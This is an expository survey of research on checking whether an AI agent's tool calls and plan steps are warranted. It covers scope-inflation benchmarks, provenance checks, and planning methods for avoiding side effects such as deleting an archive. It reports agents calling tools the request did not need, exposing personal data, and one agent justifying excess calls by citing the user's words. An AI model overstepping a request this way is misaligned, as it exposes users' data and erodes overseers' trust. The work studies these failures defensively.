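Suppose a user asks the agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent knows the date, the new time and a description of the event, and the goal is for the event to be updated. The calendar offers tools for searching, reading, creating, updating and deleting events, all related to the request. But updating an event requires its identifier, which only the search tool supplies. The agent therefore sees only the search tool at first, then only the update tool. The contract lists the identifier as a fact that the search produces, which gives the search a causal link to the update.

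This standard is stricter than any removal test because it also rules out a plan with no redundant steps if a shorter plan exists. In the website example, the agent would see build-report, then a tool that makes space, then publish, but never lock-site, log-in-again or email-staff.

Which tool it would see for making space is a matter of luck. A contract lists the facts a tool produces but not the ones it destroys, so delete-archive and compress-images lead to the same state, in which "space" has been added and "archive" is still true. The search keeps whichever it tries first and discards the other as a duplicate. If delete-archive comes first in the list of tools, the agent never finds out that it could have compressed some images. Babu and Iyer also describe a version that chooses the path π with the lowest combined cost and risk:

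score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ · Σ rᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of each tool on the path, rᵢ is its risk and λ is the weight given to risk. This version would choose compress-images if someone had labelled delete-archive as the riskier tool. The main experiments use only path length.

The experiments used 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, 100 tools, and four language models. Tokens are units of text that a model processes.

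| What the agent sees at each step | Tasks completed | Wrong tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| The five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| All tools on a shortest path | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on that path | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

The middle rows suggest that a short list of tools doesn't help by itself. A tool can match the request, or be ready to run, without bringing the goal any closer. The filter helped the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most, raising its task completion rate from 48% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with or without it.

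The last row is weak evidence for the method, because an agent that sees only one tool can hardly choose a wrong one. Each task also had a single intended sequence of tools, and the filter's contracts came from the same artificial list of tools, so the result mainly confirms that the search finds that sequence. The tools were mock-ups with fixed outputs. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real tools fail, that contracts may be wrong, and that an agent with only one visible tool cannot recover. They consider the method best suited to tasks with a clear end state, and someone still has to infer that end state correctly from the request.

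*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, tested agents on lists of 25, 100 and 250 tools, with added distractors such as near-duplicates and tools that become useful only later. Agents completed 32.1% of tasks when they saw every tool and 85.7% when they saw only the one they needed next. Under the second condition, Claude Opus 4.8 completed all of its tasks but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2%, so an agent can still fail when the only tool it sees is the correct one.

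Showing the agent all the tools on a path matched the best result in the first experiment, but in the second, the agent completed only 24.0% of tasks this way because the definition had changed. In the first experiment, the agent saw the tools on one shortest path, about two at a time. In the second, it saw tools that might appear on any valid path, about 26 at a time. Filtering for tools that could contribute to the goal in some way is therefore not much better than not filtering, and the benefit comes from committing to one short route.

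### Removing calls that the request does not mention

Most tools come without such contracts, which leaves the wording of the request as the main evidence of what the user wants. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured how far agents go beyond that wording when they can read private data. Their benchmark covers eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each. For every request, annotators determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording. Any other call counts as excess, however helpful it might be. The main measure is

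scope inflation = tools called / tools needed

A value of 3 means that the agent called three times as many tools as the request required. Because an agent could also score 1 by replacing a needed tool with an unneeded one, Zhang, Wan and colleagues separately recorded what share of the needed tools the agent called. A third measure counts the categories of personal data that the excess calls exposed.

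All seven models tested went beyond the literal request. Average scope inflation ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the models overall made about 0.7 unneeded calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also skipped a fifth of the calls it needed, so its low value is not evidence of restraint. The models largely called the same extra tools, typically ones close in meaning to the request.

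Wording made the biggest difference. Each request came in a precise, a moderate and a vague version, and all three needed the same tools. Agents called almost no extra tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as needed for vague ones. In one vague request, the user asked for an update on their finances. The annotators allowed only the checking balance, but the agent also fetched the savings balance, the transactions, the cards and the account holder's details.

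That standard is open to dispute, since someone who asks about their finances may well want to know what is in their savings account. In a separate study, people put themselves in the user's position and judged 340 excess calls. They did not want 93% of the calls made for precise requests. For vague requests, they did not want 64%, welcomed 16% and had no preference about the rest. Calls that go beyond the user's words are therefore usually unwelcome, but it is much less safe to assume this when the request is vague.

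Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple decision model. Let θ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that a tool is needed. Let c⁺ be the cost of an unnecessary call and c⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and not calling it has an expected cost of θc⁻. The agent should therefore call the tool whenever

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

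If missing a needed call is four times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent calls any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. A vague request pushes many tools above that threshold. This explanation also fits two other findings: sampling the model's output less randomly did not reduce excess calls, and adding tools to the menu increased excess calls only until the menu had about 24 tools. Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and do not claim to have found the mechanism inside the models.

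Telling agents to use only the minimum data lowered average scope inflation from 1.72 to 1.18, but they also made fewer of the calls they needed. Having them restate the user's intention before acting had no effect, so a misread request is unlikely to be the main cause. An exact list of permitted tools almost eliminated the excess, but writing one requires already knowing what the task needs. When the list included unnecessary tools, agents used them, roughly in proportion to how many there were.

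SelfAudit, their proposed remedy, does without such a list. Its instructions tell the agent to do the following before it acts:

1. List the tools it plans to call and why each is necessary.
2. Identify the words in the request that justify each call.
3. Remove any call that no words justify.
4. Carry out the rest.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested justification and removal separately to find out which part matters. They used moderate and vague requests and four models that were prone to excess.

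| Instructions | Scope inflation | Needed tools called | Categories of data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2.28 | 94% | 2.26 |
| Justify only | 2.42 | 96% | 2.46 |
| Remove only | 1.74 | 91% | 1.43 |
| Justify and remove | 1.68 | 89% | 1.29 |

Writing justifications without removing anything made the agents slightly worse, perhaps because having a reason made them more likely to proceed. Removal alone produced most of the improvement. Even a single sentence telling the agent to call only strictly required tools reduced scope inflation by 24%.

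Zhang, Wan and colleagues also ran a control in which the agent gave general reasons without citing the request and then made all its planned calls. Scope inflation barely changed, which they take as evidence that citing the user's words matters. But the control also removed no calls, so it cannot separate the effect of citing the request from the effect of removing calls.

An agent can justify a tool call that the user's request doesn't need. In one failure, a user asked for the latest on their social media, and Kimi-K2.7-Code planned five calls. It removed the call for analytics but kept those for posts, messages and followers, because each could include something "latest", and the one for account settings, because they belong to "my social media". The agent followed the procedure and tied all four remaining calls to the user's own words, but the benchmark allowed only one. A reviewer who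 asks an agent to explain its steps should therefore expect an explanation for nearly all of them.

### Tracing a call to evidence

SelfAudit has the agent check its own calls, and it checks only whether a tool is warranted. An agent can also choose the right tool and send the wrong amount of money. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, place a separate program, ProvenanceGuard, between the agent and its tools. It looks for evidence in the request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier calls. It needs the agent's plan, which states the subtask that each call is for. The check has three stages:

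1. **Tool.** Let the call through if the tool only reads data. Otherwise, ask a language model whether the documentation makes the tool relevant to the subtask.
2. **Parameters.** Work out which values should come from the context, such as a recipient or an amount, and find the evidence for each. Then check that the call, with these values, addresses the subtask.
3. **Interpretation.** Without revealing the proposed call, ask a language model whether the context supports more than one action. If it does, block the call.

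Suppose the user wants to request $30 from Daniel. A call that sends Daniel money fails at the first stage, and a call with an amount of $300 fails at the second. Evidence doesn't have to match a value word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the program accepts a payment of $1,700. The program doesn't look for evidence for text the agent is supposed to compose, such as an email body. If the user only says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so a decision to pay fails at the third stage.

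The third stage can catch a choice that the request leaves open, which every removal test misses. Delete-archive and compress-images would both make space for the report, and nothing in the request favours either. Under She and colleagues' definition, the program should therefore block delete-archive and let the user choose. The archive's value doesn't affect this, so the program would be just as strict about a choice between two harmless ways of compressing images.

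In the test, people or reference solutions determined which records of agents' actions contained a step the request did not support. She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two single prompts, one that only asked a model for a verdict and one that also told it to look for evidence. The table averages the results over 11 language models. Agent-SafetyBench is a broader set of safety tests, from which they used only the cases meant to show whether an agent acts when necessary information is missing. WorkBench contains ordinary office tasks.

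| Measure | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for evidence | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported actions missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported actions missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Acceptable records stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful records stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Asking for evidence helped even in a single prompt. Dividing the check into stages had the greatest effect on vague requests, and on WorkBench it more than halved the number of successful records that the program interrupted. The benefit varied with the model. With GPT-5, the simple prompt missed fewer unsupported actions on WorkBench than ProvenanceGuard did (2.3% compared with 7.4%) but stopped more successful records (45% compared with 13%). The 14.5% in the third row comes from only 34 records, too few to show whether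 the program interrupts more acceptable actions than a simple prompt does. The extra stages raised the average cost of a check from about 0.3 to 1.1 cents.

The definition requires a call to be relevant to a subtask and the subtask to contribute to the user's request. The main gap is that the program checks only the first connection. It assumes the second because the subtask comes from the agent's own plan. If the assistant plans to tell the staff about the report, an email tool is clearly relevant to that subtask, so email-staff passes the first stage. It may still fail later, for instance if the context doesn't identify the staff. She and colleagues acknowledge that a call can fit the agent's plan when the plan itself departs from the request. They decided against having the program make its own plan, since that would take longer and the new plan could be wrong too.

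The experiments may also understate this problem. The records contained no plans, so GPT-5 inferred each subtask after seeing the call, and a purpose inferred from a call will tend to fit that call. ProvenanceGuard also does not check calls that only read data, so it would not stop an agent from fetching a customer's whole transaction history to report one balance.

### Whether a language model can do the checking

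All these methods except causal filtering leave the final verdict to a language model. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planning skills, directly tests how well models make this kind of judgment. In its justification task, a model reads a problem and a plan in ordinary language and must decide whether a given step, or two consecutive steps, can be removed while the plan stays valid. Planning software generates the problems and determines the correct answers.

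Because the task includes pairs of consecutive steps, it is harder than removing one step at a time. A model that answers correctly would identify that lock-site and unlock-site can be removed together. But if the assistant logged in again between locking and unlocking, the two steps would no longer be consecutive and the task would not cover them. It also does not cover larger groups, such as the three steps that have to be removed together in Nakhost and Müller's four-step plan.

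The table gives scores from the original study. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on the questions with four options.

| Model | Yes or no | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| o1-preview | 88.5% | 89.2% |

These models are now at least two generations out of date, and even then the task was among the easier ones for the largest models. The task was also easy to teach. After Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on examples from eight planning domains, its score on yes-or-no questions from five other domains rose from 42% to 98%.

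Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on a harder version, in which models must produce an answer instead of choosing one. They analysed which questions the same models tended to get right and found two separate abilities. The first is working out whether an action can run and what it changes. The second is surveying all possible courses of action, for example to find the facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved only the first ability. The justification task relied relatively little on either.

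The models in this study had at most 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026, which should find the task even easier. But a model can be much better at one of the two abilities than the other. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B scored 93% on checking whether plans are valid, which a removal test requires after the step is removed, and 54% on finding facts that every plan must make true. A model like this could correctly report that a plan fails without delete-archive and still miss another plan that would have kept the archive.

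High scores on such questions are also weak evidence that a model can do the harder part of the job, which is working out the goal and what each tool does. ACPBench states the goal and the relevant effects of every action in the question, and a conventional program can then find redundant steps exactly, usually within seconds. A language model is needed when the request is in everyday language and nobody has written down what the tools do. It could translate the request and the tools into a formal problem and leave the rest to a program, but the translation is error-prone. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5 27B write programs that encoded each problem and searched its possible states. The search was correct for only 325 of 1,040 questions. The model answered all 325 correctly, but on many of the others its program had explored the wrong problem.

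## The view that effects must be checked, not purposes

Removing every redundant step from the assistant's plan leaves build-report, delete-archive and publish. This shorter plan is perfectly justified, so a reviewer who checks only what the steps are for will approve it, even though it deletes the archive.

On the rival view, the reviewer should check what the plan changes. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, point out that side effects are often causally necessary for a particular plan to reach its goal. If so, a search for steps that serve no goal will miss much of the harm that plans cause.

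### Constraints on what a plan may change

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of agents that obey an order and cause damage. A program told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Checking whether each step serves a goal finds neither fault, because the deletions achieve the goal and the robot's failure to clear up isn't a step.

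Weld and Etzioni propose two kinds of constraint. The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent from ever making condition C false. If C holds in the initial state s₀, it must hold in every later state sₖ. The constraint forbids only new violations, so an agent that must not expose private files need not protect one that is already readable. Doing nothing therefore satisfies any set of these constraints, so they can never contradict one another.

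The second, restore(C), is weaker. If C held at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal rules it out. This constraint covers habits such as closing drawers and recompressing files. The highest priority is dont-disturb, followed by the goal and then restore. An agent should refuse an order that it can carry out only by deleting protected documents, but it may leave a file uncompressed if the order requires that.

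Weld and Etzioni enforce dont-disturb by adapting how a partial-order planner looks for threats. A dont-disturb constraint protects a condition throughout the plan, as if a causal link ran from the start step to the finish step. Reordering can't remove a threat to such a link, because no step can run before the start or after the finish. So before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect conflicts with a constraint, the planner needs one of four other repairs. The examples below assume that the assistant must not disturb the archive.

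| Repair | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Someone had already deleted the archive |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition | Deletion is permanent only if the recycle bin is off, so the planner makes sure it is on |
| Evade | The constraint allows an alternative | The constraint is "the archive or a backup exists", so the planner first adds a backup |
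| Refuse | Always | The planner looks for another way to make space and finds compress-images |

Checking an action with e effects against a constraint of c conditions takes time proportional to e·c. It is harder to predict how these checks change the search as a whole. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and it may never stop.

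For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds a clean-up goal for every protected condition that the plan has upset. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. Clean-up steps can make new messes, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks them too.

This can go wrong when the first phase has a choice of actions. If the assistant has to restore the archive, the planner may choose delete-archive in the first phase, discover in the second that no action brings an archive back, and give up on restoring it, although compress-images would have avoided the problem. Weld and Etzioni met no such case in the tasks they investigated, and they suggest that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse. An archive needs the stronger constraint because deleting the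 only copy can't be reversed.

A restore constraint on "unlocked" would accept the original seven-step plan, including its lock-site step, because the site is unlocked again at the end. A dont-disturb constraint would forbid locking the site even briefly.

### Counting changed facts

Both constraints protect only what someone thought to mention. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) instead try by default to leave the world as close as possible to how it was. They count a fact as a side effect if the plan has changed it by the end and the change isn't part of the goal.

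| Plan | Facts changed outside the goal | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The original seven steps | report, space, archive, staff-told | 4 |
| build-report, delete-archive, publish | report, space, archive | 3 |
| build-report, compress-images, publish | report, space | 2 |

The count and the removal tests detect different faults. Deleting lock-site, unlock-site and log-in-again doesn't change the final state, so it doesn't lower the count, but replacing delete-archive with compress-images does lower it.

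Klassen and McIlraith distinguish necessary side effects, which occur in every plan for the goal, from discretionary ones. Publishing always requires a report and some space, so those two changes are necessary, while the loss of the archive is discretionary. A reviewer can ask for a plan that avoids a discretionary side effect, but the only way to avoid a dangerous necessary one is to give up the goal.

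Effects during the plan can matter too. In another of their examples, someone goes out for groceries, leaves the front door open to save effort, and locks it on returning. The final state is fine, but the house was open to burglars all afternoon. Klassen and McIlraith therefore also define a measure that adds up the changes present after each step. For the assistant's seven steps the sum is 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 22, and without lock-site and unlock-site it is 14. Part of that difference comes from the plan's length rather than from locking, because any extra step makes earlier changes last longer and so raises the sum.

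To find the plan with the fewest changes in the final state, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve:

1. Make all the original actions free.
2. Add an "end" action that can run only when the goal holds, and after which no original action can run.
3. For each fact outside the goal, add a "tick" action, which is free but requires the fact to have its initial value.
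4. For each of these facts, also add a "cross" action, which costs 1 and requires the fact to have changed.
5. Allow ticks and crosses only after "end", and require one or the other for every fact.

The planner then minimizes the number of side effects in a complete plan. The assistant's problem has seven facts outside the goal. A plan that deletes the archive ends with four ticks and three crosses, while one that compresses images ends with five ticks and two crosses, so the planner chooses to compress. But the original actions don't add to the count, so nothing makes the planner leave out log-in-again.

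### Plans and goals of other agents

Counting facts doesn't show who is worse off because of a change, so Klassen and colleagues define two further kinds of side effect in terms of what other agents can do afterwards. Considering only the acting agent's own future isn't enough, because a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter one can't.

In the main example, a robot truck must drive across a grid to a factory. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route would cut the animals off from all three. The truck can clean up to three cells, but keeping all three goals within reach would require cleaning four.

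A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached a goal before the truck acted but no longer can by any route. A policy side effect occurs when the other agent's planned way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way does. In one plan, the truck cleans cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different route. That plan blocks one goal, the wood, but breaks two of the animals' three plans. Each goal can have a weight for its importance or likelihood, and the planner minimises the total weight of what it blocks.

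The truck example is also the clearest case against judging steps by purpose. Every move towards the factory is necessary, but these moves cause all the damage. The cleaning steps contribute nothing to the truck's arrival, so no chain of causal links connects them to the goal. A reviewer who deleted purposeless steps would delete the cleaning, and the oil would remain. The reviewer would also delete the assistant's backup of the archive. Adding the protected conditions to the goal before testing the steps would prevent both deletions, but the reviewer must first know what those conditions are.

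The translation for policy side effects again uses ticks and crosses, with one pair for each plan that another agent might follow. Klassen and colleagues work backwards through each plan to find the facts that agent needs to complete it from each step, much as PLANEX computed its kernels. The planner may use a tick, which carries no penalty, if any of these sets of facts holds after the acting agent has finished. A cross carries a penalty equal to the weight of the spoiled plan.

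For goal side effects, the planner has to do the other agents' planning too:

1. Achieve the acting agent's goal and save a copy of the resulting state.
2. Restore that copy and take the role of one of the other agents.
3. Try to reach that agent's goal using only its own actions.
4. Record a free tick if the goal is reached, or a cross at the cost of its weight.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for every remaining goal.

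Klassen and colleagues tried all three translations on the truck and on adapted versions of three standard domains, which involve aircraft, floor-painting robots and warehouse hoists. The table shows four of the twelve problems. "Blocked" is the number of other agents' goals that became unreachable.

| Problem | Ordinary plan: changes | Ordinary plan: blocked | Fewest changes: changes | Fewest changes: blocked | Fewest blocked goals: blocked |
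|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 17 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor painting, a | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor painting, c | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warehouse, c | 14 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. For the truck, the planner needed half a second for an ordinary plan and 38 seconds for one that blocked as few goals as possible. Irrelevant objects also slowed it down. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in the warehouse problem without changing the task, the time needed to minimise changed facts rose from 7 seconds to 164, not counting the translation. An agent in an ordinary office would have to deal with many irrelevant objects.

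The method also assumes that the acting agent finishes before the others begin, and it does not account for any goals the others might have after their next one.

### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

The oil the truck spills does not help achieve the plan's goal, but in other plans the harm itself brings about the goal. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turn this distinction from moral philosophy into a test for plans. They give each fact a value and count it as harmful if the value is below zero.

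Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle rejects a plan if a harmful fact holds at the end and skipping some group of steps would have avoided it. The principle forbids the assistant to delete the archive if its loss has a negative value, because the archive survives when the assistant skips that step. Another principle, do-no-instrumental-harm, rejects a plan only if the harm is a means to the goal. To test this, they delete the harmful effect from one or more of the steps that cause it, leave the other effects in place, and run the plan again, skipping any step that can't run. If part of the goal now fails, the harm was a means; otherwise it was a by-product. Neither principle is always more lenient, because a harm that would have happened without the plan can still be a means to the goal.

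They illustrate this with two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If we delete his death from the effects, the five still survive, so his death is a by-product. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. If we delete the effect that he lies dead on the track, nothing stops the trolley and the five die, so his death is a means to saving them.

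Both the pull and the push pass the purpose test, since each rescue depends on its step. In the push, the harmful fact is a link in the chain that leads to the goal, and a causal-chain explanation would have to cite it as the step's contribution. An audit of purposes therefore approves the step that many people object to most strongly. The reviewer can at least find this harm by reading the facts on the chain's links. A by-product appears on no causal link, so the reviewer has to look for it among the effects that the plan doesn't use.

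The lost archive is a by-product. If delete-archive no longer made "archive" false, it would still make space for the report, and the assistant could still publish. Do-no-instrumental-harm therefore permits the plan that do-no-harm forbids. But if the description of the server had left out "space" and made the absence of an archive a precondition of publish, the loss would be a means. Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of closeness, which arises when a harm is hard to separate from the act that someone intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists it among the criticisms of the doctrine, which sometimes permits harm as a foreseen side effect but not as a means.

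Lindner and colleagues also formalise that doctrine. It requires that no step is bad in itself, that the goal includes something good and nothing bad, that no harm serves as a means, and that the final state is good on balance. The assistant's plan could pass if the report is worth more than the archive, but somebody has to supply those values.

Deciding whether a plan meets either harm principle is coNP-complete, as with perfect justification, because the program may have to consider every combination of steps or effects. Testing one effect at a time can give the wrong answer. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object can be seen, the object stays visible when either one is deleted, but not when both are. Deleting every occurrence at once doesn't work either. If someone presses a toggle switch twice, removing one press changes whether the light is on at the end,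 but removing both doesn't.

The archive's owner suffers the same loss whether it was a means to the goal or a by-product, so do-no-harm is the better test of which plans to stop. Distinguishing means from by-products is more useful for deciding how to repair a plan. A planner that can prevent a harmful by-product can keep the rest of the plan, but if the harm is a means to the goal, preventing it makes the plan fail and the planner has to find another.

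Do-no-harm applies only to the final state, so it allows harm that a later step repairs, whereas dont-disturb forbids such harm. Do-no-harm also forbids a plan that cures an existing harm and then causes it again. A restore constraint, which protects only conditions that held at the start, would allow that plan.

### Which changes matter

The main reply to this view is that counting changes treats them all alike, even though most are harmless. Suppose the server's description had a separate fact for the original quality of each of twenty images. Compress-images would then change 22 facts outside the goal and delete-archive only three, so a planner that minimised changes would delete the archive. It would make this choice because of the extra detail in the description, even though the server itself was the same.

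The experiments with the truck and the painting robots support the same conclusion. For the truck, the plan with the fewest changes altered four fewer facts than the ordinary plan but blocked just as many goals. In the first painting problem, it also altered four fewer facts but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. Klassen and colleagues don't claim that counting changed facts separates harmful changes from harmless ones, and they suggest giving some facts more weight than others.

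Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, balance the number of changes against the cost of the plan. They call the number of facts that differ between the initial and final states the plan's disruption, and minimise

cost of the plan + ω · disruption

where ω sets the importance of disruption. Unlike the earlier count, disruption includes changes that the goal requires. The assistant's two three-step plans cost the same, but their disruption is 4 with delete-archive and 3 with compress-images, so any ω above zero favours compressing.

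An exact version of the method checks every fact at the end of the plan. An approximate version penalizes each action according to how many facts it moves away from their initial values. It penalizes even changes that a later step reverses, such as those made by lock-site and undone by unlock-site. This is a mistake when measuring disruption, though a reviewer worried about temporary changes may prefer it.

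On 1,847 standard problems, ordinary optimal planning solved 948, the approximate version solved between 863 and 893 depending on ω, and the exact version solved between 123 and 138. Most of the ordinary plans had as little disruption as the plans from either version. The exact version improved on 10% of the ordinary plans when disruption only broke ties and on 37% when disruption took priority over cost, but those figures cover only the few problems it could solve. The difference was sometimes large, as in one satellite problem where the lowest-cost plan cost 9 and changed eight facts, while a plan that cost 12 changed three.

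These experiments don't measure how much harm such a planner would prevent, because they give every fact the same weight. Pozanco and colleagues leave user-chosen weights to future work. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 talk by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, lists some ways to learn from people which facts matter. A program can ask which features of the world it may change, offer several different plans to choose from, or learn from which actions people approve. Lists of other agents' goals are another source, but a planner that protects the listed goals may sacrifice unlisted ones.

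Even a good list of protected facts doesn't settle how much of a side effect to allow. Weld and Etzioni note that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, but the question is how many. They considered a constraint requiring an agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but found that enforcing it might mean examining every plan that achieves the goal.

### Checking the effects of tool calls

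Some recent safeguards and tests for language-model agents check effects too. The strictest is *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that compares the records in a business application before and after the agent's work. Each task comes with a list of required changes, and any other insertion, deletion or update fails the task. This rule avoids the need for weights, but whoever writes a task has to anticipate every acceptable change. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 12.8% of the runs that satisfied the goal also included changes that the user hadn't authorised, which checking only the goal would miss.

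A comparison made after the event comes too late to protect the archive. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs, as Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. People write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a rule can refer to the current records, earlier actions and what the user has authorised. If the program rejects a call, the model can correct it, or the program can repair it and prove that the repaired call obeys the rules. The program guarantees only that calls obey the written rules, so someone still has to think of writing a rule that protects the archive.

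Other safeguards use a model to predict an action's effects. According to *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), these safeguards have an inconsistent effect on safety. Unreliable predictions don't fully explain this, because an agent that receives a correct warning must also act on it.

A system can check both purpose and effect. In *OSGuard* (2026), a language model reviews each action an agent proposes to take on a computer and allows it, blocks it as unrelated to the instruction, or blocks it as unsafe. Email-staff belongs in the "unrelated" category and delete-archive in the "unsafe" one. The backup is harder to classify because it is unrelated to publishing a report, but blocking it for that reason would make the deletion worse.

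## Whether a step the plan needs is one the goal needs

A removal test keeps delete-archive, while a side-effect check flags it, and both results can be right. The removal test compares the plan only with shorter versions of itself, and none of those reaches the goal without delete-archive. But the assistant could reach the goal by compressing images instead, so the step is necessary for this plan but not for the goal.

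### Necessity for the goal

An action is necessary for the goal if no plan made from the other available actions leads from the initial state to the goal. Planning researchers call this an action landmark. Gefen and Brafman (2012), in *Pruning Methods for Optimal Delete-Free Planning*, define it as an action that must be part of any plan from a given state to the goal. The plan action landmarks of Salerno and colleagues only have to belong to every reduction of one particular plan. Delete-archive meets that weaker condition, but only build-report and publish are necessary in the task as a whole, because nothing else makes "report" or "published" true.

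Compress-images isn't necessary either, since the assistant could delete the archive instead. The goal requires only that one of these actions makes space. Gefen and Brafman call a set of actions a disjunctive action landmark if every plan contains at least one of them. A fact can also be a landmark if it must be true at some point in every plan, as "space" must be here. Richter and Westphal (2014) allow any logical formula as a landmark in *The LAMA Planner*. In a delivery task, for example, every plan may need the box to be in one of two planes, although neither plane is necessary.

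Necessity is therefore too strict a condition for approving steps. A reviewer who rejected every unnecessary action would reject both ways of making space, and no plan would be left. The test is more useful for separating the steps the goal requires from those the planner chose.

A program can quickly test whether a plan still works without a given step, but testing whether the goal needs that step is harder. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) prove in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. Deciding whether every solution must use a given action is just as hard. We can add to any planning problem a "shortcut" action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal. The shortcut is necessary exactly when the original problem has no solution, so a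 fast test for necessity could be used to decide quickly whether any planning problem is solvable.

One counterexample is enough to show that an action is unnecessary. The plan build-report, compress-images, publish does this for delete-archive. To prove that something is necessary, Hoffmann and colleagues use a fast test that ignores everything actions make false. They apply it to facts, but it works for actions as well:

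1. Leave out the action in question.
2. Collect the facts that are true at the start.
3. Find every remaining action whose preconditions are in the collection, and add the facts it makes true.
4. Repeat line 3 until it adds nothing new.
5. If a goal fact is still missing, the action is necessary. Otherwise the test has proved nothing.

Without build-report, the collection never includes "report", so publish never becomes available. The test can miss necessary actions because it treats facts as permanent. If deleting the archive were the only way to make space and also logged the assistant out, every plan would need log-in-again, but the test would still count the initial "logged-in" as true.

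### Whether an action begins a cheapest plan

A reviewer may settle for knowing that a step was a good next move. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *Is This a Good Decision?*, call this question action optimality checking. An action a is optimal in a state s if some lowest-cost plan from s begins with it. If s′ is the state after the action and h*(s) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from s, the condition is

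h*(s) = cost(a) + h*(s′)

An action can be optimal without being necessary to reach the goal. On a road map in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, a traveller can get from A to D in two moves through E, or in three through B and C. The shortest plan starts with the move to E, but the traveller can reach D without it.

The obvious method is to compute both sides of the equation with A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the state with the lowest estimated total cost. Eisenhut and colleagues need only one search, because they tag the states that it reaches by way of the questioned action:

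1. Put the current state in a queue without a tag, and the state after the action in the same queue with a tag.
2. Take out the state with the lowest estimated total cost. If there is a tie, prefer a tagged state.
3. If the goal holds in that state, stop. The action is optimal if the state has a tag.
4. Otherwise, add the states that one more action can reach. Each inherits its tag, or lack of one, along the cheapest path to it, and a tagged path wins a tie.
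5. If all the states in the queue have tags, or none do, the answer is already certain. Otherwise return to line 2.

This problem is also PSPACE-complete, and many test cases went unsettled. Eisenhut and colleagues took 1,589 problems from planning competitions and randomly picked two actions executable in each initial state, which gave 3,178 cases. With 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per case, the single search settled between 1,616 and 1,648 of them, depending on how it estimated costs. Two full searches in a row settled between 1,507 and 1,572. The single search was often faster than finding a lowest-cost plan. With one cost estimate, it settled 106 cases in under a tenth of a second where ordinary A* needed at least a minute or failed.

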